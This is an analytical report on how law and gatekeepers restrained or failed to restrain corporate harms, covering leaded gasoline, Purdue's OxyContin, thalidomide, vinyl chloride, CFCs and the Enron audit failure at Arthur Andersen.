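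National blood surveys began only in 1976, so the researchers estimated children's blood lead for 1940 to 1975 from the amount of leaded gasoline the country burned, based on the relationship between the two from 1976 to 1993. They then converted blood lead into lost IQ using a pooled study of children in several countries, and multiplied by the number of people exposed.

The total IQ loss is less certain than it looks. The paper gives 80% margins of error for the number of people exposed (170 million above 5 micrograms, plus or minus 2.8 million), but none for the IQ loss. Those margins don't account for the possibility that the relationship between gasoline and blood lead was different before 1976. The total also includes lead from paint and pipes, though the researchers call gasoline the dominant source from the 1940s to the late 1980s. But blood tests miss some of the lead that builds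 up over a childhood, so the true loss could be larger. A loss of a few points per person is a reasonable reading.

The evidence that removing lead from gasoline lowered blood lead is stronger. McFarland and colleagues cite research showing that blood lead rose and fell by corresponding amounts in countries that raised and cut gasoline lead at different times. General improvements in health or housing would not have matched the timing of each country's changes in gasoline lead.

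### Sales abroad and in aviation

As rich countries stopped buying the lead additive, its last maker, the US company Innospec, bribed officials elsewhere to keep up sales. Innospec pleaded guilty in 2010 to charges that included bribing Iraqi officials, and its British subsidiary admitted bribing officials in Indonesia. Stanford University's record of the case lists about $6.3 million in illicit payments and $60 million in profit from the contracts. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, Innospec settled with American and British authorities for $40.2 million, only about two-thirds of that profit, even though the settlement also covered illegal sales to Cuba. Algeria was the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, and its stocks ran out in July 2021, according to the United Nations' environment agency (UNEP, 2021).

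Small piston-engine aircraft still burn leaded fuel because many of their engines need its high octane. EPA formally found in October 2023 that their emissions endanger the public. The finding obliges EPA to set emission standards, but EPA has not announced their scope or timing, according to the National Academies' *Understanding the Transition to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration published a plan to end the use of leaded fuel by 2030, or 2032 in Alaska. FAA (2026) requires airports to keep offering leaded fuel until safe substitutes are widely available.

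The FAA is still testing three unleaded aviation fuels. *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here* (Ryan, 2026) reports that none of their developers supports mixing its fuel with a rival's. The FAA has yet to set a detailed schedule for the national changeover. Offering an unleaded alternative has not been enough to end sales of leaded fuel. *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales* (Walsh, 2026) reports that one San Diego airport sold more than a million gallons of leaded fuel in two years while also stocking an unleaded one.

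## The case of prescription opioids

In 1923 a company could sell leaded gasoline without federal permission. Opioid painkillers were far more tightly regulated when Purdue Pharma began selling OxyContin in 1996. The FDA had to approve the drug and the wording of its label. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) registered every company, pharmacy and doctor that handled it, and limited how much of its active ingredient could be made each year. Regulators could therefore act before anyone was hurt. The epidemic that followed is linked to more than 900,000 American deaths since 1999 (Mulvihill, 2026, *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve*).

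### The label and the sales campaign

OxyContin is a tablet that releases oxycodone, a drug similar to morphine, over about 12 hours. The slow release let Purdue put more oxycodone in each tablet than ordinary pills held. Anyone who crushed the tablet got the whole dose at once. Yet the label the FDA approved in 1995 stated that delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug", a claim Purdue had run no trials to test.

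According to GAO's *Prescription Drugs* (2003), a report by Congress's auditors, FDA officials thought the slow release would make the drug less attractive to abusers. They did not realize that people could dissolve the tablet and inject it. The label also told patients not to crush the tablets, which may have shown abusers how to misuse them.

Nobody has established who wrote the sentence about abuse. Marketplace's *How one sentence helped set off the opioid crisis* (2017), which draws on unsealed court papers, reports that a draft label from December 1994 did not contain it. It appeared in August 1995 among changes that Purdue sent back to the FDA. A few months earlier, Purdue's market researchers had told the company that proof of a lower risk of abuse would greatly increase sales. Purdue maintains that the FDA suggested the sentence. Curtis Wright, who led the FDA's review, testified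 that he did not remember who wrote it. Two years after leaving the agency, he took a job at Purdue. Officials who may later want to work for a company have a reason not to antagonize it, though Wright's job does not prove that he favored Purdue in 1995.

Doctors had mostly reserved opioids this strong for cancer and severe pain. Purdue wanted the much larger market for back pain and arthritis, so it sent its sales staff to family doctors. It increased its sales representatives from 318 to 671 and the doctors they targeted from 33,000 to 94,000, according to *Harmful Marketing*. The representatives earned an average salary of $55,000 and yearly bonuses of up to $240,000. A physician said in a promotional video that fewer than 1% of patients became addicted, according to KFF Health News' *Purdue Pharma Made Improper Claims Regarding Painkiller OxyContin, GAO Report Says*. By 2001 OxyContin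 was the country's most prescribed brand-name narcotic for moderate to severe pain, with sales of more than $1 billion a year.

### How oversight failed

News reports of OxyContin abuse began to appear in early 2000. According to a DEA chart (2003), mentions of this type of oxycodone in emergency-room records rose from 100 in 1996 to 14,996 in 2002. In July 2001 the FDA removed the sentence about abuse from the label and added its strongest warning. It also sent Purdue two letters, which carry no fine, citing misleading advertisements in medical journals. In the 2003 letter, which Public Citizen reproduces, the FDA objected that the advertisements left out the risk of death.

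The DEA could have limited the supply directly, but it kept raising the production limit. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) found that the DEA allowed manufacturers to make more than four times as much oxycodone in 2013 as in 2002. The agency made no significant cut until 2017, when it lowered the limit by 25%.

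Wholesale distributors were supposed to act as a further check by reporting suspicious orders to the DEA. About 1,400 manufacturers and distributors had to file these reports, but the agency's central database held reports from only eight of them. The others mostly sent their reports to field offices, which did not enter them in the database. When the Inspector General asked for those reports, the DEA could not find them. Distributors meanwhile filled orders that should have alarmed them. The Charleston Gazette-Mail reported in 2016 that over two years they had shipped nearly nine million pills of hydrocodone, another opioid, to one pharmacy in a West Virginia town of about 400 people.

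The DEA's strongest tool was the immediate suspension order, which let it stop a company from handling controlled drugs without first holding a hearing. In 2016 Congress made these orders harder to issue. The Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act required the agency to show a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat of death, serious bodily harm or drug abuse. That is difficult to show for a distributor, because its pills reach patients only through a pharmacy. But the Inspector General found that the agency had rarely used the orders since 2013, three years before the law passed.

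Pharmacists are also supposed to refuse prescriptions that have no medical purpose. In a 2024 lawsuit, the Justice Department accused the pharmacy chain CVS of filling prescriptions from known "pill mills", practices that sell prescriptions to almost anyone who pays. The government alleged that CVS employed too few staff and rewarded speed, so pharmacists did not stop to check prescriptions (Richer, 2026, *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case*). CVS strongly disputes the allegations and says the standards it had to meet were vague and kept changing.

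### The states that required triplicate forms

An older and much simpler rule did protect people. In 1996, California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas required doctors to write prescriptions for the most tightly controlled medicines on special forms with three copies. The doctor and the pharmacy each kept one copy, and the third went to a state agency that looked for irregularities. California had introduced the first such program in 1939. Doctors disliked the paperwork and the scrutiny, and many never ordered the forms, so they could not prescribe drugs like OxyContin.

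Purdue learned this from focus groups before the launch. The researchers it hired recommended that "the product should only be positioned to physicians in non-triplicate states". Alpert, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*, used the difference between the states as a natural experiment, in which outside circumstances expose some groups to a change and spare others. They compared the change in overdose death rates after 1996 in the five triplicate states with the change in the rest of the country. This removes fixed differences between the two groups and national trends that affected both equally.

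Before the launch, overdose death rates were higher in the triplicate states but rising at a similar pace in both groups. By 2000 the other states were receiving about 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person, and their death rates had overtaken those of the triplicate states. From 1996 to 2000 the other states had 1.3 more overdose deaths a year per 100,000 people than expected from the comparison with the triplicate states, an increase of 31%. The excess grew to 4.5 in 2001–2010 and 7.8 in 2011–2017. By the study's estimate, if the other states had required the forms when OxyContin arrived, they would have had 34% fewer overdose deaths over the whole period, and 45% fewer opioid overdose deaths.

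Several checks support this reading. Most hydrocodone products did not need the special forms before 2014, and the two groups of states received almost identical amounts of hydrocodone per person. The gap also remained after the researchers accounted for every other kind of explanation they could measure, including unemployment, city size and later drug policies. No other combination of five states had such low growth in overdose deaths in all three periods.

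Indiana and Michigan help to show why triplicate prescription forms mattered. Both states stopped requiring the forms in 1994, and their overdose deaths then rose almost exactly as in states that had never used them. The five states that still required the forms when OxyContin launched also dropped them later, the last by 2004, yet their death rates stayed comparatively low. If the forms had worked only by making doctors cautious, Indiana and Michigan should have kept some of the benefit too. Alpert and colleagues conclude that the lasting difference came from Purdue's marketing. The company concentrated on doctors who already prescribed a lot, so the states it neglected at the launch continued to get less of its attention.

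The triplicate forms deterred misconduct by reducing the gain from it instead of raising the expected sanction. Purdue expected too few prescriptions in the states that required the forms to justify a separate sales effort, so no agency had to catch it misleading doctors there. The company understood that the rule reduced its sales, and its 1999 budget set aside $750,000 for a program to influence the regulation of opioid prescribing in those states.

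The study's weakest evidence is on the marketing itself, because Alpert and colleagues had no state-by-state figures for Purdue's early spending. They inferred it from the launch documents and from payments to doctors in 2013–2016, which were 44 to 71% higher per person in states without the rule. Their extrapolation that OxyContin explains 79% of the national rise in overdose deaths since 1996 is much less secure than the comparison between states, because it requires estimating what would have happened nationally without the drug. They did not try to measure how much pain went untreated because doctors avoided the forms, so the study does not establish the rule's net benefit.

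### Two guilty pleas

The first lawsuits ended quietly, in small settlements. West Virginia sued Purdue in 2001 over its marketing and settled in 2004 for $10 million, and many of the documents were sealed. Among them was the focus-group report, which stayed in a courthouse envelope for 13 years until a judge let Marketplace read it. Unlike the tobacco settlements, which made the companies' documents public, this one kept evidence from other states and from doctors who were still prescribing the drug.

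In 2007 Purdue admitted that it had marketed OxyContin as less addictive than other opioids "with the intent to defraud and mislead", and paid about $600 million. Three executives also pleaded guilty and paid $34.5 million, according to *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective*, but none went to prison. OxyContin brought in $3.1 billion in 2010, so the company's penalty equaled about ten weeks of that year's sales.

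The misconduct continued in other forms. In a second guilty plea, in 2020, Purdue admitted that it had falsely told the DEA it had an effective program to keep its drugs off the black market. It also admitted paying doctors, through a speaker program, to prescribe its opioids, and paying an electronic records company to send doctors information that encouraged more opioid prescriptions. The 2007 conviction did not make the company honest, although nobody can tell how much worse Purdue would have behaved without it.

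Federal judge Madeline Cox Arleo sentenced Purdue on April 28, 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Purdue Pharma's $5.5 Billion Criminal Plea Deal Approved by Judge* (2026) divides the criminal penalty into a $3.54 billion fine and a $2 billion forfeiture. The government agreed to accept $225 million, about 4% of the total, and to credit the rest to other claims in Purdue's bankruptcy. It had good reason to accept less, because Purdue had filed for bankruptcy in 2019 and could not pay everyone, so any further money for the federal government would have come out of what the states and victims were due. But the headline figure greatly overstates what the company paid for its crimes.

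Prosecutors charged only the company. Arleo said she had sent drug dealers to prison for selling OxyContin, while "those who started the epidemic will not serve a sentence". The Sackler family, which owned Purdue, denies wrongdoing.

Purdue ceased to exist on May 1, 2026, when its bankruptcy plan took effect. Its business passed to Knoa Pharma, a foundation-owned company that does not have to maximize profits. The New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Secures Approval of Purdue Bankruptcy Plan* (2025) reports that a court order bars the new company from marketing opioids or lobbying. Creditors will get about $7.4 billion, according to Davis Polk's *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring* (2026), an account by Purdue's lawyers. The Sacklers are to provide $6.5 billion to $7 billion of it over 15 years. An earlier plan failed in 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled that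 it could not shield the family from lawsuits by people who had not agreed to it.

Because the payments are spread out, they cost the Sackler family less than the total suggests. The family owes $1.5 billion at the start and another $1.4 billion over the next three years. If the total is $6.5 billion and the family pays the rest in equal yearly amounts, the payments are worth about $4.5 billion today at a discount rate of 8%. The family received about $10.7 billion from Purdue between 2008 and 2018, after the first guilty plea, and says nearly half went to taxes on behalf of the business. If so, the settlement takes back most of what the family kept from those years but adds little or no punishment.

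### What individual victims receive

Up to $865 million of the $7.4 billion is for people harmed by Purdue's drugs and their families. Almost 140,000 people filed claims. Those who qualify can expect about $8,000 or $16,000 each before lawyers' fees, depending on how long they took the drugs.

Reuters reported in *After waiting years for justice, many Purdue opioid victims are defeated* (2026) that the bankruptcy judge had rejected more than 40% of the claims by April 2026. Most of the rejected claimants had not answered a request for records showing that Purdue, not a generic manufacturer, had made the pills. The request went out in May 2025, nearly four years after the deadline for claims. Doctors usually record the name of a drug but not its maker, and many states require doctors and pharmacies to keep records for only a few years. Mary Anne Blanton's mother, who died in 2017, had been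 prescribed opioids for decades and received more than 200 pills a month during one two-year period, but Blanton cannot prove that Purdue made any of them.

The earlier plan would have paid $3,500 to people who gave a sworn statement in place of records, and up to $48,000 to people with records and more serious injuries. ProPublica's *Purdue settlement leaves opioid victims behind* found that lawyers removed the sworn-statement option during confidential talks, and that the judge and lawyers never discussed the change in depth in open court. Supporters of the new plan point out that it raises the minimum payment to $8,000 and should pay people faster.

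The settlement is still easier on victims than a lawsuit would be. According to Reuters, no individual has successfully sued Purdue or the Sacklers for personal injury. Children poisoned by leaded gasoline could not show which product had harmed them, whereas many opioid victims know which drug harmed them but cannot show which company made it. The years Purdue spent in bankruptcy made that proof harder to find.

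### Settlements across the industry

Lawsuits over opioids have produced more than $57 billion in settlements with manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies and others. Most of the money goes to state and local governments, and Purdue's is the only major settlement that sets aside a substantial sum for individuals. In October 2026 CVS agreed to pay $315 million and add safeguards to its opioid dispensing to end the Justice Department's case. It did not admit wrongdoing. Like Walgreens and Walmart, CVS had earlier agreed to settle with the states for billions of dollars.

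The consulting firm McKinsey had advised Purdue to send its sales staff even more often to the doctors who prescribed most. In December 2024 McKinsey also agreed to pay $650 million to resolve federal criminal and civil investigations of that work. It did so through a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge and later drop it if the firm meets agreed terms. A former senior partner pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice for destroying records.

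The $57 billion comes to about $63,000 for each of the 900,000 people who died. US agencies typically value a life at more than $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Many of the 900,000 deaths involved illegal drugs, and no company is responsible for all of them. But even if the companies caused only one death in ten, they would be paying about $630,000 for each death they caused.

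### The shift to heroin and fentanyl

In 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that was harder to crush or dissolve. *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition* attributes the new tablet to commercial pressure. Many people dependent on the old tablets switched to heroin. Alpert and colleagues cite earlier research, some of it their own, which found that heroin deaths then grew faster in states where more people had misused OxyContin. When dealers began mixing fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, into heroin, deaths from synthetic opioids also grew faster in those states.

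The triplicate states largely avoided this as well. Before 2010, they differed from other states mainly in having fewer deaths from prescription opioids. After 2010 they also had fewer heroin deaths, though the difference was not statistically significant, and from 2014 they had far fewer deaths from synthetic opioids.

Seventeen years passed between the first reports of abuse in 2000 and the DEA's first large cut in oxycodone production in 2017. Opioid prescriptions fell by more than 36% between January 2017 and August 2019, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Drug Enforcement Administration allowed huge growth in painkiller supply* (2019). The production cut was probably not the main reason, since prescribing had been declining since about 2012. The fall in prescriptions did not bring deaths down. Drug overdoses killed more than 100,000 Americans in 2022, most of them through illegally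 made fentanyl. Limits on supply in 2001 could have kept many people from becoming dependent, but by 2017 many dependent people were buying drugs that neither the FDA nor Purdue controlled.

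## Harms that law stopped sooner, and what case histories can prove

The FDA kept thalidomide off the American market 35 years before it approved OxyContin's misleading label in 1995. Thalidomide, vinyl chloride and ozone-destroying chemicals are among the best cases for the view that law can restrain companies before the harm becomes enormous.

### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal marketed thalidomide as a sedative with no side effects, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Its American licensee, Richardson-Merrell, applied to the FDA in September 1960, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). The application went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist who had joined the agency seven months before. At the time, a drug could go on sale if the agency raised no objection within 60 days, according to HowStuffWorks' *Frances Kelsey Stopped Thalidomide in Its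 Tracks, and Changed the FDA Forever*.

Kelsey objected that the studies were incomplete and asked for more proof of safety. Each time she found the reply inadequate, the 60 days started again. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* describes how Merrell's representatives badgered her by phone and complained to her superiors. She withheld approval for more than a year, while people in over 20 other countries could buy the drug. Thalidomide came off the German market in November 1961, after doctors linked it to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its American application four months later.

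WETA counts more than 2,500 babies affected by thalidomide in Germany and 17 in the United States. The United States had over three times West Germany's population, so a similar rate would have meant about 8,000 cases. The 17 cases occurred because Merrell had already given tablets to doctors for trials, which needed no approval at the time, and because some women got the drug abroad.

Kelsey did not know about the birth defects when she first withheld approval. According to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, a Grünenthal employee took samples home to his pregnant wife, and their daughter was born without ears on Christmas Day 1956. The danger went unnoticed for four years. Kelsey could withhold approval without evidence of harm because the law required the seller to show that the drug was safe, whereas Kehoe's rule for leaded gasoline had put the burden of proof on the critics.

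The outcome still depended heavily on one official. Smithsonian magazine's *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of 'Thalidomide Babies'* calls it a stroke of luck that the application was assigned to her. A less stubborn reviewer could have let the 60 days run out. Congress removed that weakness in 1962 by barring new drugs from sale until the FDA explicitly approved them.

### Vinyl chloride

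Factories make PVC plastic from a gas called vinyl chloride. In 1954 the American chemical manufacturers' association set the workplace limit for the gas at 500 parts per million (ppm). Soffritti, Sass and colleagues use company papers in *Vinyl chloride* to show how the industry learned that this limit was too high and hid what it knew. In May 1959 a toxicologist at Dow wrote to another manufacturer, B. F. Goodrich, that 500 ppm would cause "appreciable injury" to full-time workers. In 1964 a Goodrich doctor found workers whose finger bones were wasting away. The company's medical director asked a colleague to find out "as quietly as possible" whether another plant had the same problem.

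By 1972 the Italian scientist Cesare Maltoni had found cancer in animals that breathed vinyl chloride at 250 ppm, half the legal limit. American and European companies signed an agreement to keep his results secret. When they met in Washington that November, a British company's representative refused to discuss the research until everyone had cleared the tables of note paper. Two months later a federal research institute ordered the industry to hand over everything relevant to the gas's hazards. Company representatives met the institute in July 1973 and did not mention the cancers at 250 ppm.

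In January 1974 Goodrich told the government that workers at its Kentucky plant had died of angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer that only about two dozen Americans developed each year. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the exposure limit for vinyl chloride, a chemical used at the plant, to 50 ppm in April. In October it adopted a limit of 1 ppm, which took effect in April 1975 after the industry lost a court challenge.

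Industry forecasts of the cost of OSHA's vinyl chloride standard ran as high as $90 billion and 2 million jobs. One critic called the rule "simply a requirement for liquidation of a major industry", as quoted in *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard*, a page on the Cry Wolf Project's advocacy site. But the main producers complied fully within 18 months, according to *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment. They spent $228 million to $278 million, about a quarter of what OSHA's own consultant had predicted. Within a year of the rule, one company was selling a new process that removed leftover gas from the plastic and improved production.

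The government acted 14 months after Goodrich's announcement and 16 years after the Dow letter. It moved quickly once it had the evidence, but for most of those 16 years the companies decided what evidence it got.

The danger was hard to deny because the cancer was so rare. Four workers at the plant had died of it between 1968 and 1973, and four deaths from a common cancer would have looked like chance. An industry-commissioned study found that vinyl workers died at 75% of the rate expected for American men, with no cause of death significantly raised. But people in work are healthier than the general population, and the study included many recent hires who had not had time to develop cancer. Brain cancer is less distinctive and has been much harder to link to the gas. Industry-funded researchers reported an excess of brain cancer among vinyl workers in 1991, but two of them publicly retracted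 that conclusion two years later at the industry's request.

OSHA had far less success with lead smelters. In 1978 it cut the limit for lead in workplace air from 200 micrograms per cubic meter to 50, and gave the smelters that recycle old batteries five years to comply. The Office of Technology Assessment found that by 1994 most of these plants exceeded even the old limit. They had relied on respirators and better hygiene instead of rebuilding, and never widely adopted the new smelting methods OSHA had counted on.

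### Chemicals that destroy ozone

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in aerosols in 1977, several years before most of Europe, according to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). Other uses of CFCs continued.

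DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, argued for waiting. It explained in a 1986 statement that it had expected any ozone loss to be gradual and the science to advance quickly, so "further regulatory decisions should await the findings of the scientific research". By then British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. DuPont came to support the treaty and then committed to a total phaseout by the turn of the century, as Glas set out in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*.

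Glas attributed the change to advances in the science. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, give more weight to profit. CFCs were becoming less profitable and DuPont had promising substitutes, but customers had little reason to pay more for them while CFCs were still available. American rules alone would have let foreign rivals keep selling the cheaper CFCs. A treaty bound the rivals too and created a market for the new chemicals. Maxwell and Briscoe also credit the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation, so DuPont's interests only partly explain the treaty, though they do explain why the company best placed to obstruct it helped instead.

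Governments later tightened the treaty into a ban, which has ended 99% of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). Progress was slower on methyl bromide, a pesticide the treaty also covers. American strawberry growers said they had no adequate replacement and won exemptions for years after the 2005 deadline.

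### Late lessons and false alarms

The European Environment Agency, which advises the European Union, has made the best-known attempt to learn from such histories. For its 2001 volume, it chose 14 well-known hazards whose effects scientists understood well enough to judge how governments had handled them. It asked each contributor to identify the first credible warning, the response, the costs and benefits, and the lessons. A British factory inspector reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers, but Britain did not decide to ban the last common type of asbestos until 1998.

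The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added cases including leaded gasoline and vinyl chloride. A scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy Maltoni had helped found, advised the editors on what to include.

Several causes of delay recur. Officials were wrongly certain that a product was harmless, and some diseases appeared only decades after exposure. Prevention costs money immediately and everyone can see who pays, while the harm from doing nothing comes later and falls on people nobody can yet identify. Companies and established scientists often opposed action. In the preface to the 2001 volume, the agency's director judged that a lack of political will had mattered even more than a lack of trusted information.

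Many of the authors had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on ozone, had helped discover the ozone hole. Such authors know the details well but are unlikely to conclude that their own warnings were overblown.

All 14 cases in the first volume were real dangers that governments had once regarded as harmless. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite error, needless regulation, but received none they considered suitable. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

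Only four cases qualified. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn against a blight that did not return. In 1976, after a new flu strain infected soldiers at an army base, the government vaccinated 40 million Americans against an epidemic that never came, and the program caused some deaths. Only the other two cases restrained what companies could sell. They were a 1977 rule requiring warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener, and the FDA's reluctance to allow irradiated food.

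About a third of the 88 cases were real risks, and in another third the science was unsettled. The rest included scares that led to no regulation. The low count of false alarms therefore depends on how one treats the unsettled cases. If all of them proved harmless, false alarms would make up well over a third of the list instead of 5%. Cambridge Network objects that "high confidence" was the authors' subjective judgment. Some of their other decisions are also questionable. For example, they refused to count the halt in building American nuclear plants as a false alarm partly because nuclear electricity was expensive, which has no bearing on whether the plants were dangerous.

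A more basic objection to both volumes is that their editors mostly chose cases by how they ended. If governments had acted promptly on 90 of every 100 sound warnings, an editor looking for neglected ones could still have filled two books. Hansen and Tickner's list has a similar limit. It came largely from a few critics of regulation, so it can't show how often regulators in general are mistaken. The cases of thalidomide, vinyl chloride and CFCs are skewed the other way, because people cite them as examples of the law working.

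A fairer method is to choose cases by the warning, before looking at the outcome. A research project described on Grantome, a database of grants, set out to do this with more than 40 public alarms from 1947 to 1973. This can show how often alarms prove justified, but it misses dangers that nobody raised publicly.

### What separates short delays from long ones

The delay between the first documented warning and a binding restraint ranged from nothing to 53 years in these six cases:

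| Case | First documented warning | Binding restraint | Delay | Delay from a later start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline (US) | 1923: health experts object | 1976: court upholds EPA's limits | 53 years | 11 years from Patterson's 1965 paper |
| Tobacco (US) | 1950: large studies of lung cancer | 1998: Master Settlement Agreement | 48 years | 34 years from the 1964 consensus |
| Prescription opioids (US) | 2000: reports of OxyContin abuse | 2017: first large cut in production | 17 years | 16 years from the FDA's 2001 label warning |
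| Vinyl chloride (US) | 1959: Dow toxicologist's letter | 1975: 1 ppm limit takes effect | 16 years | 14 months from Goodrich's 1974 announcement |
| CFCs (worldwide) | 1974: chemists' warning | 1987: Montreal Protocol | 13 years | 2 years from the 1985 report of the ozone hole |
| Thalidomide (US) | 1961: doctors abroad link it to birth defects | 1960: FDA withholds approval | None | None |

The order depends on where the count starts. Measured from Patterson's paper, leaded gasoline took less time than CFCs did from the chemists' warning.

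Law avoided delay in only one case, by requiring FDA approval before sale. But the FDA also approved OxyContin, so the requirement helps only if the reviewer insists on evidence. The requirement works best before a product has customers and a sales force.

A visible and specific injury sped up the response to vinyl chloride and ended thalidomide sales abroad. By contrast, the harm from leaded gasoline could not be seen in any one child. Yet smokers' lung cancer was visible and specific, and the tobacco companies still resisted for decades. CFCs were restricted even though they had no identifiable victims, although the ozone hole gave the public something definite to fear.

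Cheap substitutes help end a harm sooner mainly when the companies causing it can profit from them. The European Environment Agency notes that an equally effective alcohol additive was available when leaded gasoline went on sale. It did not shorten the delay in removing lead, because the makers of the lead additive would have lost their business to it. DuPont, by contrast, expected to sell the replacements for CFCs, and vinyl chloride producers could keep selling the same plastic. Cigarette companies had no comparable product to switch to.

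The small number of companies defending a product is a weaker explanation for why law stopped some harms sooner. It fits thalidomide, which only one company wanted to sell in the United States, and CFCs, where DuPont's change of position removed the most important opponent of limits. But only a few companies made the lead additive, and they protected it for half a century. What those companies stood to lose seems to have mattered more than their number.

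Six cases are too few to settle how much each feature contributed. In the pattern that fits them best, law acted quickly when a company had not yet started selling or could obey and still make money. When obeying threatened the main business, companies spent years fighting the evidence.

### What case histories can show

Case histories are good evidence of how restraint works or fails because they follow decisions step by step. They show that Kelsey's power came from the burden of proof, and that vinyl chloride regulators were slow because they lacked evidence the companies already had. Internal documents also reveal motives. No statistical study would have uncovered the agreement to hide Maltoni's results or Purdue's decision to avoid states with triplicate forms.

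A single case can also disprove a general claim. The vinyl chloride case shows that an industry can be wrong when it says a strict limit would ruin it, and the leaded gasoline case shows that companies may keep selling a product after independent scientists have demonstrated that it is dangerous.

But no number of such histories can establish how often law succeeds. Most of the revealing documents come from lawsuits and leaks, so historians know most about companies that somebody sued or exposed. An estimate would also have to cover misconduct that law deterred and misconduct that companies kept hidden.

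## Audit failures from Enron to FTX

The makers of vinyl chloride could hide their cancer findings because no outsider had a right to see them. By contrast, a company that sells shares to the public must let an independent accountant, the external auditor, examine its books every year and publish an opinion on them. Auditors are the standard example of gatekeepers, but they failed to stop three large frauds between 2000 and 2022.

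### What an auditor promises

An auditor tests a sample of transactions, confirms balances with banks and customers, and questions the managers' estimates. A clean opinion means the auditor believes the accounts give a fair picture in all material respects, so it does not cover small errors or the quality of the business. It offers "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. An auditor who is not satisfied can qualify the opinion or refuse to give one, and lenders may then withdraw their money.

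A company pays its own auditor, and for most of the twentieth century its managers in effect chose the auditor too. An auditor who refuses to sign may therefore lose the client. Economists and judges expected auditors' concern for their reputation to outweigh this conflict of interest. Linda DeAngelo argued in 1981 that a large audit firm has little reason to protect a dishonest client, because it would keep only that client's fees and, if discovered, could lose the fees from all the others. Judge Frank Easterbrook used the same reasoning in 1990 when his court rejected a suit against Ernst & Young, now EY.

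### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, was worth more than $60 billion on the stock market at the end of 2000. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five firms that audited nearly all large American companies.

Enron hid losses in off-balance-sheet entities, separate companies whose results it left out of its own accounts. The rules allowed this if an independent investor controlled the entity and put up at least 3% of its capital. For a group of entities called the Raptors, the supposedly independent investor was a partnership run by Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow. The Raptors promised to compensate Enron if some of its investments lost value, so Enron reported no loss when those investments fell. But the Raptors' main asset was Enron's own stock, and when that fell too, they could not pay. An inquiry by Enron's board later found that the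 Raptors had concealed almost $1 billion of losses.

An auditor could have exposed the scheme by asking who would lose money if a Raptor failed. Fastow's partnership put $30 million into the first one and took out $41 million before the entity had protected Enron against anything, so the partnership had nothing left at risk. Some people at Andersen saw the problem, including Carl Bass, a partner in the group that ruled on hard accounting questions. He objected to the Raptors, and Andersen took him off Enron's work in March 2001 after Enron complained.

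Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, including $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen also billed $5.7 million for advice on Fastow's partnerships and a related entity, and then audited the results. In February 2001 its partners discussed dropping Enron but decided to keep it, noting that fees could reach $100 million a year.

Enron accounted for just over half a percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so DeAngelo's argument should have applied fully. But for David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, Enron was almost his entire practice. He stood to lose most of his business if he refused to sign, while partners around the world shared the risk to the firm's name. Andersen had also survived earlier scandals. In June 2001 it paid $7 million to settle SEC charges over its audits of the trash company Waste Management, and most clients stayed.

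Journalists and investors exposed Enron. In September 2000 the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* warned that energy traders were reporting profits they had only estimated. Short sellers, who make money when a share price falls, began betting against the company that autumn. The *Journal* reported on Fastow's partnerships in October 2001. Enron then corrected several years of accounts and went bankrupt on December 2, a little over 14 months after the first warning.

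In October 2001, as the SEC began asking questions, Andersen's staff shredded large quantities of Enron papers. They stopped in November, when a subpoena arrived. Prosecutors charged the whole firm with obstruction of justice, and a jury convicted it in June 2002. Andersen gave up auditing public companies that August, and nearly all of its 28,000 American employees had to find other work. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had not required jurors to find that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. By then almost nothing remained of the firm, and prosecutors had grown warier of charging large companies.

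The sanction was far larger than anything Andersen had earned from Enron, but most of the people it hurt had never worked on the Enron account. It also left Andersen with little to pay the victims. Enron's shareholders recovered about $7.2 billion, mostly from banks, and only $72.5 million of it came from Andersen. With only four large audit firms left, a threat to close another became less believable.

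### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

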